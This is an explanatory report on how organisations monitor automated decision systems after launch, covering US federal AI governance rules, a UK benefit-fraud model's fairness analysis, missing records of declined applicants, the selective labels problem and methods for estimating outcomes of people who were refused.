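In Catalonia's health system, a central service evaluates AI tools for the teams that use them. It aims to establish whether each tool stays safe, fair and effective in routine use, which would give a public body evidence about fairness after launch, although the structures are at an early stage. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches*, which compares several countries, found little national or regional coordination of evaluation elsewhere.

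The information committees receive may omit differences between groups from the start. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), an interview study, found that these hospitals engaged with equity only to a limited extent while developing their AI governance. If a committee does not ask about differences between groups before it approves a model, staff have little reason to compare groups in later monitoring.

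### US federal agencies: the boards and the minimum practices

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules on AI governance for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, and the larger agencies also had to convene an AI governance board within 90 days. An official at the level of deputy secretary must chair the board, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. Its members must include officials responsible for civil rights, privacy, law and statistics. On paper, such a board has the seniority and expertise to examine whom a system turns away.

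Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes a system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions on federal benefits, loans, public housing or hiring. Having a human review the output does not exempt a system. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to follow seven minimum practices for these systems or stop using them.

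Before launch, an agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. After launch, the agency must monitor the system for adverse impacts, train the operators and maintain human oversight. It must also give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and let users and the public submit feedback.

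The monitoring rule requires some of the work needed for an outcome report. Agencies must conduct testing and periodic human review, where feasible, to identify problems, including possible violations of civil rights law. An agency would probably have to compare groups to find discrimination, but OMB does not tell it to do so. OMB also does not require anyone to send the results to the governance board. Findings could easily reach the board through the chief AI officer, who must set up the monitoring process and is a board member. They could also go no further than a programme manager, because OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept risks.

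OMB's list of ways in which AI creates risk includes cases where nobody can readily tell that a decision was made, such as when a system "silently declines to take an action". The right to appeal is of little use to people affected by such a decision.

Whether AI counts as high-impact under M-25-21 also depends on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Many of the British employers the ICO studied had probably misjudged the same distinction. An agency that classes a screening tool as support would not have to monitor it under M-25-21, so its board might never learn how many people the tool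 screened out.

### What agencies had done by the deadline, and since

Federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI systems every year. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the entries, counts 3,611 systems at 41 agencies, of which 445 are high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of those, according to GovExec (2026). Some, such as a tool that summarises clinical data and a call-centre voice bot, make no decisions about individuals.

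The tally found only 16 systems with an appeal process. It probably understates compliance, because it treats blank fields as "not stated" and includes systems still in development, which the minimum practices do not yet bind. It also relies on agencies' own reports, so a completed field does not prove that the safeguard works.

Around the deadline, FedScoop's reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared the agencies' answers with their updated inventories. The results were mixed (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

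| Agency | What its updated inventory or spokesperson reported |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | All practices in place for its one high-impact system, which removes personal information from text |
| NASA | One high-impact system, with monitoring protocols unfinished and no completed independent review |
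| State | Two high-impact systems, neither with information about an appeal process |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact system that did not yet meet every requirement; a records system relabelled as not high-impact |
| Energy | Two deployed systems relabelled as not high-impact |

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had neither posted an update nor replied. Shortly before the deadline, MeriTalk reported that none of the nine high-impact systems at the FBI, part of the Justice Department, had a completed impact assessment.

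Agencies rarely used waivers. OMB lets a chief AI officer waive a practice that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. FedScoop found one in use, at the Energy Department, for the independent review of a document search tool. Relabelling a system has a larger effect than a waiver because it can remove all seven practices at once. The relabellings FedScoop describes look defensible, since the Energy Department's two systems were general office assistants from Microsoft. But agencies label their own systems, and if an agency gets a label wrong, it can lose the monitoring that might have exposed the mistake.

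The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, had identified no high-impact AI systems. In September 2026 its inspector general concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB's deadline for such boards had passed more than a year earlier.

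Other evidence from autumn 2026 is no more encouraging. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. Human oversight is one of the seven practices, and reviewers are among the few people who could notice a wrong refusal.

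*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and recommends that they collect and apply lessons from past purchases. Doing so could help agencies negotiate access to the data they need for monitoring, but it would not show how the people subject to the systems have fared.

### The UK's benefit-fraud model

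The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has gone further than these agencies in one respect, by comparing outcomes between groups for a model in live use. The model flags possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. An official makes the final decision, but a genuine claimant whom the model flags may wait longer for money they urgently need.

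The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had only a limited ability to test for unfair effects on people with protected characteristics, partly because claimants do not have to answer its equality questions and many leave them blank. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had also pressed for assurance, and the DWP committed to reporting to Parliament each year on how its data analytics affected protected groups and vulnerable claimants.

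In February 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) carried out a fairness analysis and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" between groups, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion. The public learned of these results only in December 2024, when the *Guardian* reported on documents the DWP had released under freedom of information law.

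That summer, the department had said that the model raised no immediate concerns of discrimination, partly because a human takes the final decision. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a difference in outcomes can have a legitimate cause. But although the department's analysts had the figures, anyone who received only their conclusion, whether in Parliament or on a senior committee inside the department, would not have known that there was a difference to explain.

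The DWP is the clearest example here of an organisation that obtained outcomes by group after launch, though it is less clear that a governance body examined them. Duke's governance body receives information about a tool after approving it, but mainly about the quality of the tool's text. Most of the boards that Hadley and colleagues studied focused on the period before launch. US federal boards are senior enough to demand results by group, and M-25-21 lets them decide whether to do so.

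## What is recorded about declined cases, and what is missing

A governance body can see only what somebody has recorded about declined cases. Most organisations keep some record of the people they decline, such as their answers, their score and the date of the refusal. Few know much about people who never managed to apply, and hardly any know how the people they declined would have turned out if accepted.

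### From arrival to later outcome

The table follows one person through an automated decision. It describes a typical pattern, and practice varies between organisations and sectors.

| Step | Usual record | Usual holder | Common gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person arrives | Web visits, advertising data | Advertising and analytics suppliers | People who never saw the offer or ruled themselves out |
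| They start the form | Pages viewed, partly completed form | The organisation or the form's supplier | People who could not open or use the form |
| They complete it | Answers and documents | The organisation | Explanations that had no place on the form |
| The system scores them | Inputs, score, perhaps the model version | Often a vendor | How much each factor counted |
| The organisation decides | Result, reason codes, any human override | The organisation | Any decision on people whom the system ranked too low to consider |
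| They hear the result | Copy of the notice | The organisation | Whether they understood it, or received one at all |
| A later outcome follows | Repayments, performance reviews, test results | The organisation, for people it accepted | The same facts for people it declined |

People who drop out before they finish applying leave almost no record. A blind applicant's screen reader may not work with the form, and someone without the right identity document may stop at the first page. Either is recorded, if at all, as a visit that ended early. Others never visit, such as someone who looks at house prices and gives up, so they are never counted as declined. US mortgage data cover only people who apply, and that pool is shrinking, according to NCRC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for fair access to credit.

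Sometimes the organisation does the early filtering itself, for instance by choosing who receives an offer in the post. US lenders that send preselected offers must keep the criteria they used to choose recipients, according to *Comment for 1002.12* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. An analyst could use those criteria to work out what kind of person the lender left out, but not to identify individuals.

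A completed form leaves a much better record, but the lender may not have to keep all of it. If software makes the decision using only the items that staff entered, the CFPB lets the lender keep those items and discard the rest of the written application. For example, an applicant might report a low income and explain in a separate box that she has just returned from maternity leave. If the system takes in only the income, the lender can discard the explanation. Anyone who re-examined the refusal later would see a low income and probably agree with the decision.

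US lenders also keep application records for a limited time, generally 25 months under the CFPB's rules, or 12 months for business credit. Many loans run longer than that, so by the time a lender knows how a quarter's borrowers have performed, it may have deleted the files of the people it refused in the same quarter.

A vendor often does the scoring and keeps its method secret, as SCHUFA did. The organisation using those scores can report them for the people it declined but cannot explain them. It may also depend on the vendor to know when the model changed.

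Vendors publish performance figures, but these may not hold for the people an organisation deals with. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers usually build a model for a different population or setting from the one where it is used. It cites an outside evaluation of a widely used model, made by the health records company Epic, that is meant to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. The evaluators could count the missed patients because sepsis shows up in a patient's records whether or not the model raises an alert. A lender can't count its mistaken refusals in the same way, because its records don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid.

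At the decision step, whether a refusal is recorded depends on whether anyone made an explicit decision. A lender normally records each refusal. An employer that sorts 2,000 candidates by score and interviews the top 50 may never record a rejection for the other 1,950, who stay in the database as "under review". A count of rejections would then leave out almost everyone the system turned away.

The last row of the table has two problems even for people the organisation accepted. The organisation may record only a rough proxy for what it wants to know. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness and supervisors' reviews as a proxy for job performance. A prejudiced supervisor's review can make a good hire look like a mistake. The organisation may also never learn of an outcome, as when a discharged patient falls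 ill again and goes to a hospital in another network.

A blank in this row at least shows that the outcome is unknown, but some datasets fill it in. Medical researchers and developers often label patients who never had a laboratory test as not having the disease. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, call this "disparate censorship" when doctors test some groups less readily than others. Their example is cardiovascular disease, for which doctors have tested and diagnosed women too rarely. A model trained on such data may underestimate how often women have the disease and recommend fewer of them for testing. A committee that looked at the data would not see that any results were missing, because every patient has one recorded.

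### How the choice of pool changes the finding

A lender can calculate an approval rate from the people at any of several steps above. So far the invented lender has counted only completed applications. In its second quarter, 12,000 people started the form (10,500 from group A and 1,500 from group B), and 2,000 of the 12,000 abandoned it.

| Second quarter | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
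| Started the form | 10,500 | 1,500 | |
| Completed it | 9,000 (86%) | 1,000 (67%) | 0.78 |
| Approved | 5,600 | 400 | |
| Approval rate among people who completed the form | 62% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Approval rate among people who started it | 53% | 27% | 0.50 |

A third of group B gave up on the form, compared with a seventh of group A. When the lender counts everyone who started, group B's approval rate drops from 40% to 27% and the impact ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio drops because group B's members were only 0.78 times as likely as group A's to finish the form. Group B's finishers were 0.64 times as likely as group A's to get a loan, and multiplying 0.78 by 0.64 gives 0.50.

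Both figures are correct. A committee testing the scoring model should use the figure for completed applications, since the model scored no others, but a committee checking whether the whole process shuts people out needs the figure for everyone who started an application. Even then, it can't count every abandoned form as a refusal. Some of the 500 people in group B who left may have found a cheaper loan or disliked the interest rate, and others would not have qualified. But if the form timed out before slower readers could finish, the lender turned those people away just as a refusal by the model would have, and it has no record of refusing them.

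Real mortgage data allow this kind of comparison. In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) analysed more than 37 million US applications from 2018 to 2024. They separated four points at which an applicant can leave: the application stays incomplete, the applicant withdraws it, the lender denies it, or the lender approves it and the borrower turns down the offer. Looking only at denials would miss the other three. The data still cover only people who began an application, which is the limit that NCRC describes. Anyone can study these data because each reporting lender's loan-level register is online (CFPB, *2025 HMDA data on mortgage lending now available*), but few other automated decisions have a comparable public record.

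The choice of pool also lets an organisation improve its figures without treating anyone better. Suppose the lender put a short eligibility check at the front of its form, and 300 of the 600 people it would have declined in group B left when the check told them they were unlikely to qualify. Group B would now have 700 completed applications and the same 400 approvals, a rate of 57%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.64 to 0.92 with no extra loans to group B. The check might save people a pointless application, but a board that saw only the ratio would think the problem had nearly gone away.

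An approval rate in a board paper therefore needs a note next to it stating which pool of cases it is calculated from and any change to the steps cases go through before entering that pool.

### Selective labels: why the outcome of a refusal stays unknown

The lender could fix many of the gaps described so far by logging abandoned forms, storing whole applications and asking its vendor for model versions. But even complete records would not show whether the 4,000 people it declined would have repaid.

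*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. In machine learning, a label is the true outcome of a case. In the paper's bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. Economists had worked on the same kind of problem much earlier, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) cites work by James Heckman in 1979 and Charles Manski in 1989.

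The problem can be written in one line. Let A = 1 if the organisation accepts a person and A = 0 if it declines them. (This A has nothing to do with the lender's group A.) Let Y = 1 if the person has a good outcome, or would have had one if accepted. Labels are selective when the organisation observes Y only for people with A = 1. The share of all applicants with a good outcome is then

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | A=1) × P(A=1) + P(Y=1 | A=0) × P(A=0)

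The vertical bar means "among", so P(Y=1 | A=1) is the share of good outcomes among accepted people. The organisation knows three of the four terms on the right: the share of people it accepted, the share it declined, and the share of accepted people who had good outcomes. It never observes P(Y=1 | A=0), the share of declined people who would have had good outcomes if accepted.

In the second quarter the lender accepted 60% of completed applications, and 95% of those borrowers repaid. If q stands for the unknown share, then

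P(Y=1) = 0.95 × 0.60 + q × 0.40 = 0.57 + 0.40q

Of the 10,000 applicants, 5,700 repaid and 300 defaulted. The lender declined the other 4,000 and doesn't know how many of them would have repaid. The share of all applicants who would have repaid is 57% if none of the declined applicants would have (q = 0) and 97% if all of them would have (q = 1). The lender's records are consistent with every figure in that range.

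The two ends of the range are not equally likely. If the scoring model works at all, the people it declined were on average worse risks than the people it accepted, so q is probably below 95%. To say how far below, the lender would have to make an assumption or collect more evidence.

The range is 40 percentage points wide, equal to the share of applicants the lender declined. The same holds within each group. The lender declined 38% of group A's applications and 60% of group B's, so the ranges are 38 and 60 points wide, and the lender knows less about group B than about group A.

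#### What a high repayment rate leaves open

When an executive tells the board that "95% of our loans are repaid", the figure covers only accepted applicants. It is P(Y=1 | A=1), and it means that few of the people the lender approved went on to default. A wrongful refusal is a declined applicant who would have repaid. The share of declined applicants who would have repaid is q, a separate term in the equation, so the repayment figure would be 95% whether the lender had wrongly refused nobody or 4,000 people.

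A lender can even raise its repayment rate by refusing good customers. Suppose it tightened its threshold and declined another 1,000 of the 6,000 people it had approved, of whom 150 would have defaulted. It would then have 5,000 loans and 150 defaults, and its repayment rate would rise from 95% to 97%. Directors who watch only that rate would see an improvement, even though the lender had refused 850 more people who would have repaid.

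#### Why more of the same data does not help

Unlike most statistical uncertainty, this range would not narrow with a bigger sample. If the lender had 100,000 applications in the same proportions, the range would still run from 57% to 97%.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which the records cannot show which of two models is better. Outcomes are visible for a quarter of the population, and half of those are good. One model predicts a bad outcome for everybody and the other predicts a good outcome for everybody, so each is wrong about half the visible cases. If every hidden outcome is bad, the first model is wrong about an eighth of the whole population and the second about seven eighths. If every hidden outcome is good, these error rates are reversed. The records are identical in both situations, and collecting more of them in the same way would not show which situation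 is real.

An accuracy figure in a committee paper usually comes from cases with known outcomes, so it can miss wrongful refusals. Liu, Molinari and Velez argue that such figures may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if the people whom judges denied bail would not have reoffended. They add that the documentation regulators require may systematically leave these people out. An organisation could therefore comply fully and still have no record of its wrongful refusals. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

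#### What an organisation can still measure

Selective labels do not affect comparisons of approval rates between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that these comparisons require knowing only who applied and what the lender decided. The fall in group B's approvals from 600 to 400 is therefore a solid finding, even without repayment data. But equal default rates in both groups would not show whether the fall was justified, because they cover only borrowers.

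*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* also distinguishes outcomes that exist but were not observed from outcomes that never occurred. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, and a later test can show which. But a person who was refused a loan neither repaid it nor defaulted on it, and a rejected job candidate has no performance in that job. An organisation may be able to recover an unobserved outcome by linking its records to someone else's. It can at best estimate an outcome that never occurred, perhaps from how the person managed a loan elsewhere.

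### How retraining can make an exclusion permanent

Organisations regularly retrain their models on recent data. If a model is too hard on some group, retraining can make the problem worse, because the recent data contain outcomes only for people the previous model accepted.

This loop has already begun in the invented lender's data. In the first quarter, group B supplied 600 of the 6,000 loans that a new model could learn from, or 10%. In the second quarter it supplied 400, or 7%. Those 400 went to the members of group B whom the model rated highest, so the new data contain nothing about the people it has just begun to refuse. If the next model makes less certain predictions about group B and declines more of its members, the group will supply even fewer loans in the quarter after that.

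A model trained on accepted cases estimates a different probability from the one its owner wants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses this in the notation above, with X for what the organisation knows about a person. The owner wants P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome for anyone with those characteristics, but the model estimates P(Y | X, A=1), the chance for people with those characteristics whom somebody has already accepted. If nobody of a certain kind is ever accepted, the model can only make predictions about them by extrapolating from people who are unlike them. Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples do not solve this problem, because they assume that every kind of person had some chance of acceptance.

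#### Simulations of a group that never gets in

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) studies the extreme case, in which a system keeps declining everyone with certain characteristics through every update and so never observes an outcome for any of them. The paper calls this "censoring". Its main example is people without a credit history, who can't build one because lenders refuse them for lacking it. The paper puts the number of Americans in this position at about 26 million.

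Such an exclusion might be correct if the people excluded would have defaulted. The system's owner cannot tell, because the data would look the same whether they would have defaulted or repaid.

The researchers simulated lenders so that they knew every applicant's true outcome, which the owner normally cannot see. In each simulation, they trained the lender's first model on data with all of one group's good outcomes deleted. Over 12 rounds, the lender took in about 100 new applicants a round, along with people reapplying, approved those the model gave a better than even chance of repaying, and retrained the model on the results each time. The researchers compared this lender with one that had started from complete data. The table gives the results from the first of their eight set-ups, in which the group made up 15% of the population. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a random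 good case above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Simulated lender | Accuracy on cases with known outcomes | True accuracy for all applicants | Group's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from complete data | 0.779 | 0.777 | 58.6% |
| Started without the group's good outcomes | 0.795 | 0.671 | 0% |

Even with retraining, the affected group's approval rate stayed between 0% and 3% across the eight set-ups, compared with 34% to 66% for the lender with complete data. In all eight, the faulty system had lower true accuracy than the sound one but scored higher on the cases whose outcomes the lender could see, so a committee comparing the two on ordinary performance reports would have chosen the faulty one.

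The exclusion can begin even when the data is sound. In another simulation, the lender adjusted its approval criteria once, in the first period, as a real lender might during a recession. This caused every later model to decline the whole group, while overall approval rates stayed similar to those of a lender that had made no change. Chien and colleagues found the same pattern after a shift in how the group's characteristics appeared in the training data, which could happen if a form stopped requiring proof of home ownership, for example.

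#### Perfect repayment and nine tenths refused

Chien and colleagues showed that the loop can happen. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the only limit on how far it can lead a model astray is the model's own range. "Performative" prediction changes the behaviour of the people it concerns, as when applicants adjust their finances to suit a lender's criteria. The proof does not depend on any such change.

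It rests on a small example with two types of applicant. Nine in ten applicants are of the first type and one in ten are of the second, and all would repay. The model has a single adjustable number, which starts at zero and has a fixed maximum. At zero, the model treats both types alike and the lender accepts everybody. The higher the number, the more the model favours the second type.

If the number starts anywhere above zero, the lender accepts only the second type of borrower. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining the model on them moves the number straight to its maximum, and the model gives the first type the worst possible rating. If the lender could retrain on everyone's outcomes, the number would return to zero. Instead, it wrongly refuses nine tenths of its applicants and reports a repayment rate of 100%.

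The example is artificial, because a realistic model has many adjustable numbers and need not lower one type's score whenever it raises the other's. But it would still have no data on the first type. Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a more realistic lending simulation, built on US credit scores for Black and white applicants, with 100,000 observations a round for 400 rounds. A model trained only on accepted applicants ended up further from the ideal than one that also used cautious assumptions about declined applicants. Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference, which fits Mansouri's point about collecting more data of the same kind.

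#### How often this happens in practice

Most of this evidence comes from simulations with the flaw built in, so it shows what can happen, not how often it happens. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested for the problem in real data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide whether each call needs an investigation. A call they decide not to investigate is a declined case, and the risk is that a child in danger gets no help. The data covered 83,311 referrals concerning 47,305 children. For investigated cases, it included whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years.

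The researchers trained one model on the workers' decisions and another on what happened in the investigated cases. The second model gave fairly low risk scores to the calls that workers confidently dismissed. If it had rated many of those calls as dangerous, either the workers or the model would have been wrong. The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed many more calls, all of them correctly. With the altered data, the model did badly on the dismissed calls, and checking only the investigated cases did not reveal the problem.

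The result from the unaltered data is only mildly reassuring for that hotline, because agreement between the workers and the model does not prove either of them right. The researchers wanted to study cases in which experts agree because they share a bias. Allegheny's workers also dismissed only a small number of calls with high confidence, which left few complete gaps in the model's outcome data. A lender with a fixed cut-off score has a much larger gap, because nobody below the cut-off gets a loan.

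An organisation cannot settle the question by analysing its existing data more closely. In Chien and colleagues' simulations, excluded groups began to recover only when the lender approved some of their members, for instance by accepting 1% of declined applicants at random or by telling people what they could change to qualify.

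## Estimating what would have happened to people who were declined

The invented lender's records do not show what share of its 4,000 declined applicants would have repaid (q in the equation above). The lender can estimate this share in four ways: accept some applicants it would normally decline, compare lenient reviewers with strict ones, infer outcomes from similar people it accepted, or find out whether declined applicants repaid loans from other lenders. These methods differ in cost, and even more in what the lender has to assume.

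### Random acceptance

Random acceptance means accepting a small random share of the cases a system would decline, to see how they turn out. Suppose the lender picks 200 of its 4,000 declined applicants at random and lends to them on its usual terms, and 170 of them repay. That puts q at 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 90%. So about 3,400 of the 4,000, give or take 200, would have repaid, and the lender was wrong to decline them. Putting 0.85 into the equation gives 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.91, so about 91% of all applicants would have repaid. Before the experiment, that figure could have been anything from 57% to 97%.

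The lender still can't tell which declined applicants would have repaid. If it had accepted all 4,000, it would also have taken on about 600 defaults. If each default costs the lender half the loan on average, it breaks even on these applicants once it earns about 9% on each loan that is repaid. A board with these figures can discuss whether the cut-off is right.

The method needs few assumptions. The draw must be random, so staff can't pick the most promising cases, and the lender must follow up all 200 borrowers and treat them like any others. If some people have already borrowed elsewhere and turn down the offer, the result covers only those who still wanted the loan. The main drawbacks are delay and financial losses. The lender must wait until the loans have had time to default, and 30 of the 200 borrowers default, compared with the 10 it would expect among 200 ordinary borrowers.

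Group B makes up 600 of the 4,000 declined applicants, so a random sample of 200 would include only about 30 of its members. The margin of error for 30 people is about 13 percentage points either way, compared with 5 for 200 people, which is too wide for a firm estimate. The lender should therefore oversample group B, for example by drawing 200 people from each group. To combine the results, it must count each sampled member of group A as 17 declined applicants and each sampled member of group B as 3. Otherwise group B would count for half of the overall estimate, although it makes up only 15% of the people declined.

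#### A lender that approved loans at random

Few lenders have published results from random acceptance. An exception is Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) analysed 59,593 applications to Monedo, including 1,967 that it had approved at random from everyone who applied. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the loans Monedo approved in the normal way, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those it approved at random.

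Monedo's scoring model was therefore useful. The company historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the two sets of borrowers came from the same population, 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have fallen behind, and the other 16% to 27% would have been good customers. This is a rough inference from the published figures, but it shows that accepting applicants at random can largely support a lender's refusals as well as undermine them.

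#### Accepting the people a model is least sure about

An organisation can also choose exploratory cases deliberately. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire.

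The researchers trained two screening models on the applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on later ones, retraining them as they went. One model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

Applicants who differ from those the company has interviewed before get a larger bonus. The bonus shrinks as outcomes accumulate, so members of a group continue to be selected only if those selected earlier do well.

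| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model using the predicted chance alone | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with the uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The model without the bonus more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, even though the researchers kept retraining it. The model with the bonus more than doubled that share, but its hiring rate was somewhat lower than the other model's.

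The company did not use either model to choose whom to interview, so the models' hiring rates are estimates that rely on the reweighting method described below. The models could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. If a model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. Being hired is also a proxy for doing the job well, and the researchers had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data.

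A model with an uncertainty bonus does not select people at random, so the company can't simply scale up the results to everyone it declined. The model is better suited to keeping a group from disappearing from the data than to counting wrongful refusals.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studied how long an organisation should keep accepting people in order to learn from their outcomes, in a simplified setting where all applicants look alike. An organisation that values early results more than later ones should be lenient at first and become stricter as outcomes come in, and at some point it may be best to stop accepting anyone. It then receives no more outcomes, so a chance run of bad early outcomes can permanently exclude a whole group. If the organisation values all future results equally, its best policy never reduces the chance of acceptance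 to zero.

### Differences between reviewers

Some organisations assign cases to reviewers at random, and some of those reviewers are more lenient than others. The lenient reviewers accept people whom strict ones would have declined, so these organisations already have data much like those from random acceptance.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases accepted | 500 | 700 | 200 |
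| Accepted cases that turned out well | 480 | 650 | 170 |

Since the two sets of cases are alike, the lenient reviewer's 200 extra acceptances account for the 170 extra good outcomes. About 85% of the people whom only the lenient reviewer would have accepted had good outcomes. The method costs almost nothing and exposes nobody to new risks, because the organisation needs only a record of who reviewed each case, what they decided and how the accepted cases went.

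Comparing lenient and strict reviewers relies on three assumptions. Cases must be assigned to reviewers at random. The reviewer must affect the outcome only through the decision, and not, for instance, by coaching the people they accept. The lenient reviewer must accept everyone the strict one would have accepted. In practice, assignment is often not random. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that child-abuse hotline staff who work nights or weekends may receive quite different calls than their colleagues do.

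In the hiring data, the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. After adjusting for job type, level and location, Li and colleagues found that a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Yet the applicants strict recruiters chose to interview were no more likely to be hired than those lenient recruiters chose, so the strict recruiters were apparently turning away people as good as the ones they interviewed.

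#### Evidence from bail judges

Much of the evidence for this method comes from bail decisions, because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges with an algorithm that predicts what defendants would do if released.

A technique called contraction works around the lack of outcomes for detained defendants. Suppose the most lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge released 80 of 100. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 10 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest, which leaves two sets of 80 people with known outcomes. They can then compare how many in each set committed a crime. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) says this work showed that algorithms can outperform some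 judges. But contraction can only test rules stricter than the most lenient judge, so it provides no information about the defendants whom even that judge detained.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses extrapolation to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose that among judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants, 16%, 18% and 20% of the people released commit misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). Extending the line gives a rate of 22% for a judge who releases everyone. A judge who releases 90 of 100 defendants sees 18 of them commit misconduct. If 22 would have done so had all 100 been released, then four of the 10 people that judge detained would have committed misconduct and six would not.

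Arnold and colleagues made this calculation separately for Black and white defendants in New York City. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in the risk of misconduct. By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 points (62%) of the gap remained between defendants with identical potential for misconduct. The gap was larger among stricter judges.

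The hypothetical lender would want to make the same comparison, between members of groups A and B who would all have repaid. Arnold and colleagues planned to apply their method to lending and child protection next. The method is weakest where it extrapolates, because nobody observes whether the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judge. Their main finding still held when they extrapolated in other ways.

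#### What reviewer data can and cannot establish

Chen and colleagues worked out when the missing outcomes can be calculated exactly from several decision-makers' data. In the example of the two reviewers, the 85% figure applies to the people on whom they disagree. It would hold for all 1,000 cases only if the size of the reviewers' disagreement were unrelated to any unrecorded factor that predicts the outcome. Chen and colleagues consider conditions like this too strong to rely on. Reviewers tend to agree on the clearest cases, good and bad, and to disagree on borderline ones.

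Without that condition, the organisation can only work out a range for the share of good cases in the whole pool. Based on the strict reviewer's figures, the share could be between 48% and 98%, depending on how many of the 500 people that reviewer declined were good cases. Based on the lenient reviewer's figures, it could be between 65% and 95%. Both pools have the same make-up, so the true share must lie between 65% and 95%. A more lenient reviewer would narrow the range further, but another hundred strict reviewers would barely change it. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest ranges of this kind and a way to train models that account for them.

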